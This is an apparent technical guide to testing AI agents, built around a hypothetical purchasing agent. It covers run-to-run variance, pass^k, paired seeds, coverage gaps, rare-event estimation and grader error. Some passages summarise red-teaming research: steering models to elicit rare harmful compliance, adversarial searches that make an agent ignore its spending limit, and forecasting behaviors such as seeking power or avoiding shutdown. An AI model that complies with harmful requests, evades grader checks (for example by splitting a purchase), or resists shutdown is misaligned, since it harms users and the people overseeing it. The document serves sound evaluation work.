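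Developers have more control over open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own servers. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode of that serving program that makes output independent of batch size and request order. With a seed, the mode can also repeat output at temperatures above zero. It is still in beta, supports only certain chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and may run more slowly. SGLang, another serving program, has had a deterministic mode since September 2025 that covers random sampling, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

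In a small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 repeated calls exactly. A model they reached through an outside provider, at temperature 1.0, reproduced none of four calls, although the provider may have discarded the seed without saying so.

The purchasing agent's developer could therefore run the simulated sellers on an open-weight model in a deterministic mode, even if the agent itself uses a hosted model. The same message history would then always produce the same reply from a seller, so any differences between runs would start with the agent and be easier to trace.

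### How much scores vary between identical runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They used each model in two agent programs at two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the full set of problems, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer runs each version of an agent only once, an apparent gain of two or three points may therefore be luck.

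Setting the temperature to zero didn't make scores more consistent. One agent using Qwen3-32B still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. The standard deviation between runs was never lower at temperature zero than at the model's recommended temperature, and it was sometimes higher.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well the agent performs. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% on average at the recommended temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at zero. If a developer tests at zero to make runs repeatable and then releases the agent at another temperature, the test scores may not match the released agent's performance.

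Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same agent usually diverge very early. For DeepSWE-preview, the first difference typically came at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical, but then the first run continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

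These tasks had no counterparty, and automatic tests graded the results, so the variation came from the agent and its environment. A negotiation adds a seller whose replies can vary and who responds to each change in the agent's messages. This could make the spread larger, but the study can't be used to estimate by how much.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many full runs each agent needs before a difference is likely to show. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, their figures follow this formula closely:

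runs per agent ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference to detect)²

With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. These run counts account only for random variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so they don't show whether the better agent would also be better on other tasks.

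### Success in at least one attempt, or in all of them

Repeated runs allow two further measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a developer runs a scenario m times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimates for that scenario are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formulas give the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, or only successes. The score for the whole test is the average over scenarios.

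For example, suppose the purchasing agent completes the headset order in eight of ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^5 is 22%. Pass@5 is 100%, because every group of five includes at least three successes. Raising 80% to the fifth power would give 33% for pass^5, but that shortcut overestimates it on average when the 80% comes from only a few runs.

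In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' combinations, the agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would solve only about 0.5% of them five times in a row. It therefore solves some tasks reliably and fails others almost every time, with mixed results over five attempts on more than a third of the tasks.

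Pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as with code that has to pass automatic tests. It would overstate the reliability of the purchasing agent, which places real orders without asking anyone. The single-attempt rate better estimates how many orders succeed. Pass^k is more useful if the same kind of order comes up every week, because it shows how often every order in a series would succeed.

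The number of repeats affects any measure of consistency. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs all agree about 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time. A developer who compares two agents for consistency should run each one the same number of times.

### Giving two agents the same seeds

When two agents face the same scenarios, sellers and tool faults, much of the luck is the same for both and cancels out in the comparison. Researchers call this method common random numbers.

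Suppose the developer runs each agent on n scenarios, and the results have a standard deviation of s for both agents. If r is the correlation between the two agents' results across scenarios, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is:

standard error = s × √(2 × (1 − r) / n)

A standard deviation of 0.45 corresponds to a success rate of about 72%. With 300 scenarios per agent and separate random draws, the correlation r between the two agents' scores is zero, and the standard error of the difference in their success rates is 0.45 × √(2/300), or 3.7 percentage points. If shared scenarios and seeds raise r to 0.6, the standard error falls to 2.3 points. Without pairing, the developer would need 750 scenarios per agent for the same precision.

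Pairing the draws can affect whether a difference is convincing. If the new purchasing agent succeeds five percentage points more often, its lead is about 1.4 standard errors with separate draws, which could easily be chance. With paired draws, the lead is about 2.2 standard errors, just above the usual threshold of two.

The correlation between the two agents' results depends on how much of a run they share. The order's difficulty and the seller's lowest price stay the same whatever the agents do, provided that each is drawn from its own random number stream. Once one agent asks for a discount and the other asks about a warranty, a model playing the seller will write different replies, even with the same seed. Giving the agents the same seed for sampling tokens helps little, since their messages will usually differ within a few words.

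If the result depends mainly on what happens after the agents diverge, the correlation can fall to zero and the standard error returns to 3.7 points. Pairing then has no effect on precision, but it reduces precision if seeds that help one agent tend to hurt the other. Suppose one agent nearly always buys from Seller A and the other from Seller B, and each seed gives one of the two sellers a hidden fee. One agent will then tend to fail where the other succeeds, so the difference between their scores will be noisier than with separate seeds.

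The developer can calculate the standard error without guessing the correlation. They subtract one agent's result from the other's in each scenario, then divide the standard deviation of these differences by √n. This standard error is correct whether or not pairing helped, as long as the scenarios are independent.

### Why repeats are not new scenarios

Running 300 scenarios ten times each gives 3,000 results, but these are much less informative than results from 3,000 different scenarios. If one scenario, such as a headset order, is unusually easy, the agent will tend to succeed in all ten attempts, and the developer will learn little from them about how it handles other orders.

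The within-scenario correlation measures this similarity. It is zero if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and one if repeats always give the same result. With n scenarios, m runs of each and a within-scenario correlation of q, the results are worth about this many independent tests:

effective number = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × q)

For 300 scenarios with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545. With the standard deviation of 0.45 used above, the standard error of one agent's success rate is 2.6 percentage points after one run of each scenario and 1.9 after ten. A developer who treated all 3,000 results as independent would report a standard error of 0.8 points, less than half the correct figure.

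A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for at least one agent. For the agent that solved 34.4% of tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If every task had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points. The observed variance is about half the variance expected in that case, which implies a within-task correlation of roughly 0.5. This estimate is rough because it comes from only ten runs.

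Further repeats soon add little. Even an unlimited number of runs on these 300 scenarios would be worth only 300 / 0.5 = 600 independent tests. Running 600 different scenarios once each would match that with a fifth as many runs as the 3,000. If more good scenarios are available, adding them is usually a better use of the budget than repeating runs.

Repeated runs are still necessary to estimate pass^k and to find scenarios where the result depends on luck. They are also worthwhile when scenarios take a lot of work to write, or when the developer cares about a particular case, such as the $1,015 order that once went through.

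### Tuning to a fixed seed set

Reusing the same 300 seeds makes daily comparisons easier, but the developer gradually adapts the agent to those seeds. If most of the simulated sellers happen to have a lowest price near $46, an agent instructed to open at $46 will score well. The agent may then do worse with sellers who would have accepted $43, or who stop negotiating after a low offer.

The score can mislead even if nobody writes instructions for particular sellers. Suppose the developer tries 20 equally good versions of the instructions, and their results have a correlation of 0.6 on the shared seeds. With 300 scenarios and the same standard deviation of 0.45, the highest score will be, on average, about three points above that version's true success rate, because the developer picked the luckiest of the 20. Running that version again on the same seeds won't remove the whole error, because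 part of it comes from how well the version happens to suit these sellers.

Regression tests should use fixed seeds, and estimates should use fresh ones. In a regression test, the order, seller and tool fault should stay the same between runs. The agent's own output can still vary, so one failure doesn't prove that a change broke something. If the agent passes each of 50 cases 98% of the time, at least one case will fail in about 64% of runs of the full suite. The developer should rerun a failed case several times with both the old and new versions before attributing the failure to the change.

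The developer should settle on the final version of the agent before drawing new seeds to estimate its success rate. In a comparison, both candidates should run on the same new seeds to keep the advantage of pairing. If the result leads to another change in the instructions, those seeds can join the regression suite, but the next estimate needs a new set of seeds.

New seeds should change the selection of orders, the sellers' prices and the tool faults. If they change only the prices in the same 300 orders, the developer can still tune the agent to those orders without noticing.

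## Finding what the test traffic leaves out

Suppose the purchasing agent completes 3,000 test orders on fresh seeds and never goes over its $1,000 limit. It could still overspend after release, because test traffic can have four kinds of gap.

| Gap | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is too rare to appear in the sample | One seller in 5,000 quotes in Canadian dollars without saying so | More runs, or more runs where trouble is likely |
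| The logs exclude the situation | The logging program drops every negotiation in which a seller attaches a file | A list of what the logs drop, and new scenarios for those cases |
| The situation arises only after release | Sellers learn that the agent accepts quotes that are about to expire | Scenarios for expected changes, and monitoring of live orders |
| The failure is in the runs, but the grader misses it | The agent splits one $1,400 purchase into two orders, and the grader checks each order separately | People who check a random sample of the passed runs |

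Williams and colleagues argue that when developers replay representative traffic, coverage largely depends on running enough conversations and having an audit that can find the misbehavior in them. This is true only as far as the old logs represent live traffic after release.

### What a clean result can rule out

If the agent overspends with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without overspending is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

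(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%, or 1,000 overspent orders in a million. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. One failure in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

If the 3,000 runs are ten repeats of 300 scenarios, equivalent to about 545 independent tests, the bound rises to about 0.55%, or 5,500 overspent orders in a million. That bound may still be too low, because a test without failures provides no data on how failures cluster. If repeats always give the same result, the developer has only 300 independent tests and the bound is 1%.

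The same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives the chance of detecting a failure of known rarity. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it, and a 95% chance would take 30 million. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that, because live use is so extensive, events nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent after release.

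### How much traffic will be of a new kind

The 3/n bound applies to one specified failure. The developer may also want to know how much live traffic will be unlike anything in the logs. The Good–Turing method estimates this share by dividing the number of kinds that appear only once by the size of the sample. Suppose the team sorts 2,000 logged negotiations by product, seller type and delivery terms, and 40 kinds appear only once. The estimate is then 40/2,000, or about 2% of future traffic. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) traces the idea to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War.

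This works because any negotiation in the logs can be treated as if it were the next to arrive after the others. It would be of a new kind only if none of the others shared its kind, which is true of 40 of the 2,000.

The estimate requires independent draws from traffic that doesn't change. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.6/n, which for 2,000 negotiations means a typical error of up to 1.8 percentage points. The estimate also depends on how the team defines a kind of negotiation. If the definition includes the exact quantity and delivery date, nearly every negotiation is the only one of its kind and the estimate approaches 100%.

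A kind of order that appeared only once in the logs isn't well tested either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the estimate to kinds with too few examples. Good–Turing estimates the share of future traffic from kinds seen exactly once by doubling the number of kinds seen exactly twice and dividing by the sample size. If 25 kinds appeared exactly twice, that share is 50/2,000, or 2.5%. With the 2% from unseen kinds, about 4.5% of live orders would be of kinds that appeared at most once in the logs.

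The agent may handle most new situations well, so these shares aren't failure rates. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to failures, bounding the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure not yet seen. The developer can check this bound after every run and stop once it is low enough. With an ordinary bound, stopping at a lucky moment would make the result too optimistic.

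A simplified version of their method works like a bet. Suppose the developer wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in a run is below 1%. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of $1. Each run without a new kind of failure multiplies the stake by 1.005, and each run with one multiplies it by 0.505. While the chance of a new kind is 1% or more, the bet doesn't make money on average, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If it reaches $20, the developer can stop and conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%. This takes 601 runs if no new kind of failure appears, and nearly 140 more for each one that does. New kinds are common early in a test and could wipe out the stake, so Li, Hays and colleagues average over bets of many sizes that start at different times.

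They tried the method on records of 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. That is weak assurance for so many sessions, partly because of how they grouped the failures. There were at most 1,033 failed sessions and 538 kinds of failure, so each kind had fewer than two examples on average, and many failures counted as new.

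### Gaps that more runs won't close

Li, Hays and colleagues looked for specific failures only in the 1,033 sessions with low success scores and counted the other 3,968 as free of failures. This was enough to compare statistical methods, but a release test that did the same would miss an agent that deleted an important file while completing its task.

If a grader catches a share s of the failures, the bound after n clean runs becomes 3/(s × n). For example, a grader that catches 70% of budget leaks raises the bound for 3,000 clean runs from 0.1% to 0.14%. The developer can estimate s by planting leaks in some transcripts, but the planted leaks may be easier to spot than real ones.

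People can also check a random sample of the runs, including those the grader passed. Li, Hays and colleagues use such checks to correct their bound. In their experiment, this reduced the number of sessions needing a reliable label from 3,045 to 896, but the test needed 8,943 sessions to reach the same 10% threshold. The guarantee also requires every real failure to have some chance of being checked. If people review only the runs the grader flags, they won't find the failures it consistently misses.

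The situations a test leaves out can matter more than the number of runs. Suppose 4% of live orders involve attached files, and the logs omit those orders. OpenAI's forecasts also left out attached files. After 3,000 clean runs on the other orders, the developer still knows nothing about how the agent handles the missing 4%. The agent could fail on all of them, so the upper bound on its overall failure rate is about 4.1%. A few hundred clean runs on new scenarios with attachments would lower that bound far more than another 100,000 runs from the same logs.

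Some situations don't arise until the new agent is live. If the developer adds a tool for paying deposits, the old logs may contain no seller who asked for a deposit, because the old agent couldn't have paid it. Williams and colleagues warn that even a sample skewed towards troublesome conversations won't be enough when a model's new abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out. Other failures arise only when several adapting agents interact. The developer can write scenarios for the changes they expect, but has no data on how often those scenarios will occur.

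### Grids and how fast they grow

A grid can reveal some of the missing situations. The team lists the traits that matter and checks the logs for each combination. Five types of order, eight types of seller, two currencies and three tool conditions (working, slow and failing) make 240 cells. An empty cell shows, for example, that the logs contain no urgent order in euros with one type of seller while the order tool was failing.

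A few runs in each cell don't prove much. Twelve runs per cell add up to 2,880, and a cell with no failures in 12 runs could still have a failure rate of 22%.

If the developer knows what share of live orders belongs to each cell of the grid, they can estimate the overall failure rate by multiplying each cell's failure rate by its live share and adding up the results. A plain average over the cells would give a rare combination as much weight as the most common one.

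When the agent deals with several sellers at once, the number of combinations grows quickly. With eight seller types and repeats allowed, there are C(8 + k − 1, k) possible groups of k sellers, which gives 36 groups of two, 120 of three and 792 of five. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in each of the 792 groups would take about 300 runs without a failure per group, or about 237,600 in all. If it also matters who replies first, as it did for the agents in Magentic Marketplace, there are 32,768 possible sequences of five.

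Teams can reduce the work by covering every pair of types instead of every group. Each group of five different types contains ten pairs, so a small fraction of the 792 groups is enough. These tests can reveal a failure that requires both a stubborn seller and one that hides its delivery charge, but they may miss a failure that also requires a particular third seller.

### Oversampling risky cases

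Suppose 2% of live orders involve a quote in a foreign currency, and the agent overspends on 2% of those. It then overspends on 0.04% of all orders, or 400 in a million. A random sample of 3,000 orders would include about 60 with foreign quotes, and there is a 30% chance that the agent would overspend on none of them.

The developer could instead devote half the runs to foreign quotes. In 1,500 such runs, the agent should overspend about 30 times. To estimate the live failure rate, the developer weights each run by its share of live traffic divided by its share of the test. The weights are 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for foreign quotes and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for the rest. The weighted failure rate is 30 × 0.04/3,000, or 0.04%.

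This is importance sampling again, but the developer changes only how often each scenario appears, so each run has one weight, which doesn't grow with the number of turns.

Oversampling weakens the check on everything else. Only 1,500 runs remain for ordinary quotes, so even if none of them fail, the failure rate could be as high as 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The problem is worse if the developer has misjudged which orders are risky. Suppose 1% of live sellers quote per carton, these orders get only three of the 3,000 runs, and the agent overspends on 10% of them. The test then has a 73% chance of missing the problem, although it adds 0.1 percentage points to the live failure rate, more than foreign quotes add. If one of the three runs fails, its weight of 10 raises the estimate by a third of a percentage point. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage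 and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the test contains many failures.

The usual protection is to keep some ordinary traffic in the sample. If half the runs come from the live mix, no weight can exceed two, and the carton orders get about 15 runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) combines such a mixture with a search that repeatedly shifts the sample towards areas where failures have appeared, then reweights the results to estimate the true error rate.

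### Rare responses to ordinary requests

A scenario that passes once may fail on a later attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests.

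Angell and colleagues avoid taking 10,000 samples by adding a vector to the model's internal values that makes harmful answers more likely. They sample from this altered model and weight each answer by how much more or less probable it is under the original. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so their much smaller estimates, some below one in a billion, are unconfirmed.

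Their results also show that wording can greatly affect whether a model complies with a request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst of 25 rewrites, none of them designed as an attack. If every simulated seller asks about the budget in the same words, a test could miss another wording that makes the agent much more likely to reveal it.

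The method requires access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers. For longer conversations, they propose multiplying the ratios from each turn, but this would again give a few runs enormous weights.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the altered one, and regularly shift samples towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. The purchasing agent's developer could do something similar with saved snapshots. When a seller splits the delivery charge from the price, the developer could continue that negotiation 20 times and count each continuation as one-twentieth of a run. This keeps the estimate correct on average, although the continuations aren't independent because they share a history.

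### Adversarial search and past incidents

In an adversarial search, a person or program keeps changing the seller's messages until the agent fails. If the 5,000th message makes the agent ignore its limit, the developer has found a fault worth fixing, but this doesn't mean that one seller in 5,000 would send such a message. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can also miss ones that would occur by looking in the wrong place. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

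Past incidents don't show how often the new agent will fail either. Three overspent orders among 400,000 live ones do indicate how often the old agent overspent, assuming someone would have noticed every case.

Both sources can still help with estimation if the developer turns the specific case into a category. For example, after finding that a quote in Canadian dollars fooled the agent, the developer can look up how often live sellers quote in foreign currencies, draw new scenarios from that category, and weight them by that frequency.

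### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures that never appear in the test by using each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query that elicits the behavior once in 1,000 attempts will usually pass a single test, but it is much more likely to elicit it than a query that does so once in a billion.

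The forecast works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, either from the model's own probabilities or by sampling many responses.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in live use.

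Suppose the developer tests 1,000 queries. The worst query has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the tenth worst has 0.01%. On this scale, a straight line through those two points means that −log p halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have a probability of 10%, and the worst of 100,000 about 32%. A single response to each of the 1,000 test queries would probably have shown no failure.

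Jones and colleagues tested this with model-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some misses were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

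Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%. Another test used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no tested instruction had given the bad action a probability above 50%, the average error was 14 percentage points, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18.

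The forecast assumes that live queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. It relies on ten scores, so one unusual query can tilt the line. The live sets in these tests were at most about 1,000 times larger than the test sets, and extending the line to billions of queries is untested.

Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst risk on unseen queries, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 rewrites of 309 requests and used 30% to predict the worst risk in the other 70%. The unseen set was only about twice as large as the set used for prediction, and nearly every request must have had rewrites in both.

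For the purchasing agent, the main obstacle is the number of negotiations required. Running each of 1,000 scenarios 100 times takes 100,000 negotiations, and most scenarios would still show no failures, so the developer couldn't tell a failure chance of one in 1,000 from one in a million. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers stop sampling a query early if it is unlikely to reach the top ten. Even so, I would use such a forecast to decide where to test further, but not to replace the 3/n bound, which doesn't assume that the line continues.

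### Writing a coverage statement

The people who decide on the release can use a coverage statement to see what the test could have found. This invented example is for a test that replays the start of each of 2,000 logged negotiations, then continues it with a simulated seller.

| Item | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Source and dates | 2,000 negotiations, drawn at random from the old agent's live orders between June 1 and August 31, 2026, and run once each |
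| Exclusions | Orders with attached files (4% of live orders), and customers who don't allow use of their data (share unknown) |
| Unseen kinds | About 2% of similar traffic, with kinds defined by product, seller type and delivery terms |
| Cells with few runs | 31 of 240 cells have fewer than five runs; nine have none |
| Smallest detectable rate | 0.15% for overspending, with a 95% chance of at least one case in the sample |
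| Grader | A database check for overspending; a model that found 27 of 30 planted budget leaks |
| Changes since the logs | A new deposit tool; two large sellers have replaced their agents |
| Cases outside the rate estimate | 60 past incidents and 400 cases from adversarial search |

The dates matter because traffic from June to August contains no Christmas rush. The exclusions should include each group's share of live orders, or a note that the share is unknown. The last row keeps cases chosen for their difficulty out of the failure rate.

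The detectable rate should reflect how many occurrences the team needs to see to notice a problem. A database check can catch a single overspent order, but reviewers may dismiss one odd transcript as an accident. Williams and colleagues accounted for this when setting a threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 conversations. They assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. To keep the chance of missing any of them at 5% or less, they needed a threshold of 0.00286%, at which a kind would appear 20 times on average. This threshold is nearly seven times the 3/n figure for the same sample.

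If the company expects 200,000 orders a year, a rate of 0.15% means up to 300 overspent orders that the test could not reliably detect. Lowering that limit to 20 would take about 30,000 clean runs, and the statement would still need its rows on exclusions and later changes.

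## Turning results into a score and a release decision

A test of 2,000 orders produces 2,000 traces and 2,000 changed databases. Before anyone can use them to decide whether to release the agent, the developer has to define what counts as success and find out how often the grader is wrong.

### Defining success and each failure

For the headset order, success could mean that the database shows an order for 20 of the right headsets at a total of at most $1,000, including delivery. If no seller can meet the limit, success means leaving without an order. An agent can succeed by this definition and still reveal its budget, so the developer should score each kind of failure separately.

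| Failure | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Spends over the limit | All orders for the same request, added together | A program |
| Orders the wrong item or quantity | The order database | A program |
| Gives up although a seller would have met the limit | The simulated seller's lowest price | A program |
| Reports the wrong total to the office manager | The final message and the database | A model finds the total in the message, and a program compares it |
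| Reveals its budget | Every message to a seller | A model, with people checking what it flags |

Some runs will end without the evidence needed to judge them, for example because the replay had no recorded answer to a new search. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Italian consultancy handles this when it tests assistants that answer questions from company documents. Each case ends as "promote", "manual review", "block" or "not evaluable", and a case with missing evidence can never end as "promote".

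Programs grade better than models when a database holds the answer. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a guide to agents that run computer networks, recommends model graders only as an additional signal. When a model has to read the messages, it helps to ask it narrow questions. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) had two Claude models grade conversations with a business-analysis agent. When the models chose an overall label for each conversation, their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they only answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user had repeated a request, and fixed rules turned the answers into a label, agreement rose to 0.81. This is evidence that the grading was more consistent, but not that it was more accurate, because two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

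The grader also has to see the whole run. To save money, Ren and Ahn at first showed their graders only the beginning and end of long reports, typically about 6% of the text. About 90% of the reports passed a check for contradictions, but when the graders read 20 reports in full, only one passed. A grader that reads only the first and last messages of a negotiation would miss the agent revealing its budget in the middle.

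### Checking the grader against people

Suppose a model grader looks for budget leaks. It catches a share s of the real leaks and wrongly flags a share f of the clean runs. If the true leak rate is p, then:

flag rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

p = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

The second line corrects the raw score if people have labelled enough runs to estimate s and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and gives an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the same bias affects graders that pick the better of two responses.

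At ordinary success rates, grader errors mainly narrow the gaps between agents' scores. Lee and colleagues use the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. With that grader, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would score 84% and one that succeeds 50% of the time would score 60%, so a real gap of 40 points would appear as 24.

When failures are rare, a grader's false flags can outnumber the real failures. Suppose the agent leaks its budget in 0.1% of runs, and the grader catches every leak but also flags 1% of clean runs. In 100,000 runs, it flags all 100 leaks and 999 clean runs, so about nine in ten flags are false. The measured leak rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. In a test of 3,000 runs, this agent would get about 33 flags. An agent that leaks twice as often would get about 36, but chance alone typically moves each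 count by about six.

The correction doesn't help much here, because the developer would have to know f very precisely. If people label 1,000 clean runs and the grader flags ten, the estimate of f is 1% with a margin of error of about 0.6 points, which is six times the leak rate. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 38,000 labelled runs. Reading the 33 flagged runs and throwing out the false alarms is far less work. The developer can then divide the number of confirmed leaks by the grader's catch rate. The grader in the coverage statement found 27 of 30 planted leaks, which puts its catch rate between about 73% and 98%, and that is precise enough when there are about three leaks.

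The correction can also fail if the grader's error rates differ between the two agents. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a new version raises the true success rate from 63% to 65%. The grader recognises 90% of the old version's successes but only 87% of the new one's, and it identifies failures equally well for both. As a result, the measured success rate falls by 0.25 percentage points. Testing on more orders would reduce the random error in this result but would not remove the bias. If the new purchasing agent writes longer messages than the old one, the grader's error rates may differ between them, so people should label runs from both.

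A grader's accuracy on one kind of material is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Zeloni and colleagues had two older OpenAI models grade 1,200 answers on whether each stuck to its source documents. They measured how often a faithful answer scored higher than an unfaithful one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The cheaper model reached 60%, although its output was always in the right format and its explanations were plausible. The stronger model reached 78% overall but only 62% on legal contracts. They therefore repeat the check for every client and whenever the grading model changes. They want at least 100 cases labeled by two people, with at least 30% of the cases in the rarer class.

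### What an average hides

Suppose agents P and Q both complete 95% of test orders. P fails at random, whoever the seller is. Q fails every order with sellers that quote per carton and completes all others. Carton sellers make up 5% of test traffic. If they grow to 30% of live traffic, P still completes 95% of orders, but Q completes only 70%.

Chen and colleagues' TurnFlow benchmark contains a real pair like this. It has 490 scenarios in five categories. The model they call OAI-5.5 passed 258 of them and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 259.

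| Category | Scenarios | OAI-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of constraints that change | 100 | 96.00% | 91.00% |
| Noticing that a request has outgrown the user's means | 79 | 25.32% | 34.18% |
| Satisfying several constraints at once | 100 | 57.00% | 54.00% |
| Putting a hard rule above a preference | 97 | 73.20% | 54.64% |
| Goal Shift: returning to an unsettled decision when the user has moved on to details | 114 | 12.28% | 29.82% |
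| All scenarios | 490 | 52.65% | 52.86% |

On Goal Shift, DeepSeek's model passed 34 scenarios and OAI-5.5 passed 14. The gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Grader error is a more serious concern. In an audit of 50 verdicts, Chen and colleagues' graders agreed with people on 88–90%, so the exact scores are uncertain. But grader errors could produce a gap of 20 scenarios only if they heavily favoured one model.

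DeepSeek's model leads OAI-5.5 by 52.86% to 52.65% when every scenario counts equally, but OAI-5.5 leads by 52.76% to 52.73% when every category counts equally. The difference would be much larger for a developer whose users often change course. If Goal Shift made up half the traffic and the other categories kept their proportions, DeepSeek's model would pass about 45% and OAI-5.5 about 39%. Without any Goal Shift, OAI-5.5 would lead by five points. Chen and colleagues describe TurnFlow as a stress test, so its mix of categories doesn't indicate how common these situations are in everyday use.

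### Ways of summarising the same runs

Each of these summaries describes agents P and Q differently. To calculate the cost, suppose that each of P's failures takes $15 of an employee's time to fix, and that Q orders the wrong quantity from carton sellers, with each return costing $90.

| Summary | Agent P | Agent Q | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 95% | 95% | Changes with the mix of orders |
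| Success with the worst seller type | 95% | 0% | Small groups can look bad by chance |
| pass^5 (success in all of five attempts) | 77% | 95% | Favours an agent that always fails in the same place |
| Cost of failures per 1,000 orders | $750 | $4,500 | Somebody has to put a price on each failure |
| Failure rate for each seller type, with intervals | 5% for every type | 100% for carton sellers, 0% for the rest | Doesn't say which agent to choose |

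The pass^5 result shows why a measure of consistency can't replace results for each group. Q is perfectly consistent because it fails with the same sellers every time. Pass^k is more useful for actions that must never happen. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which sets out a method for testing business agents, requires agents to follow safety rules in every one of three to five attempts and reports the results separately for each scenario, because one forbidden action in five attempts would still be a breach in live use.

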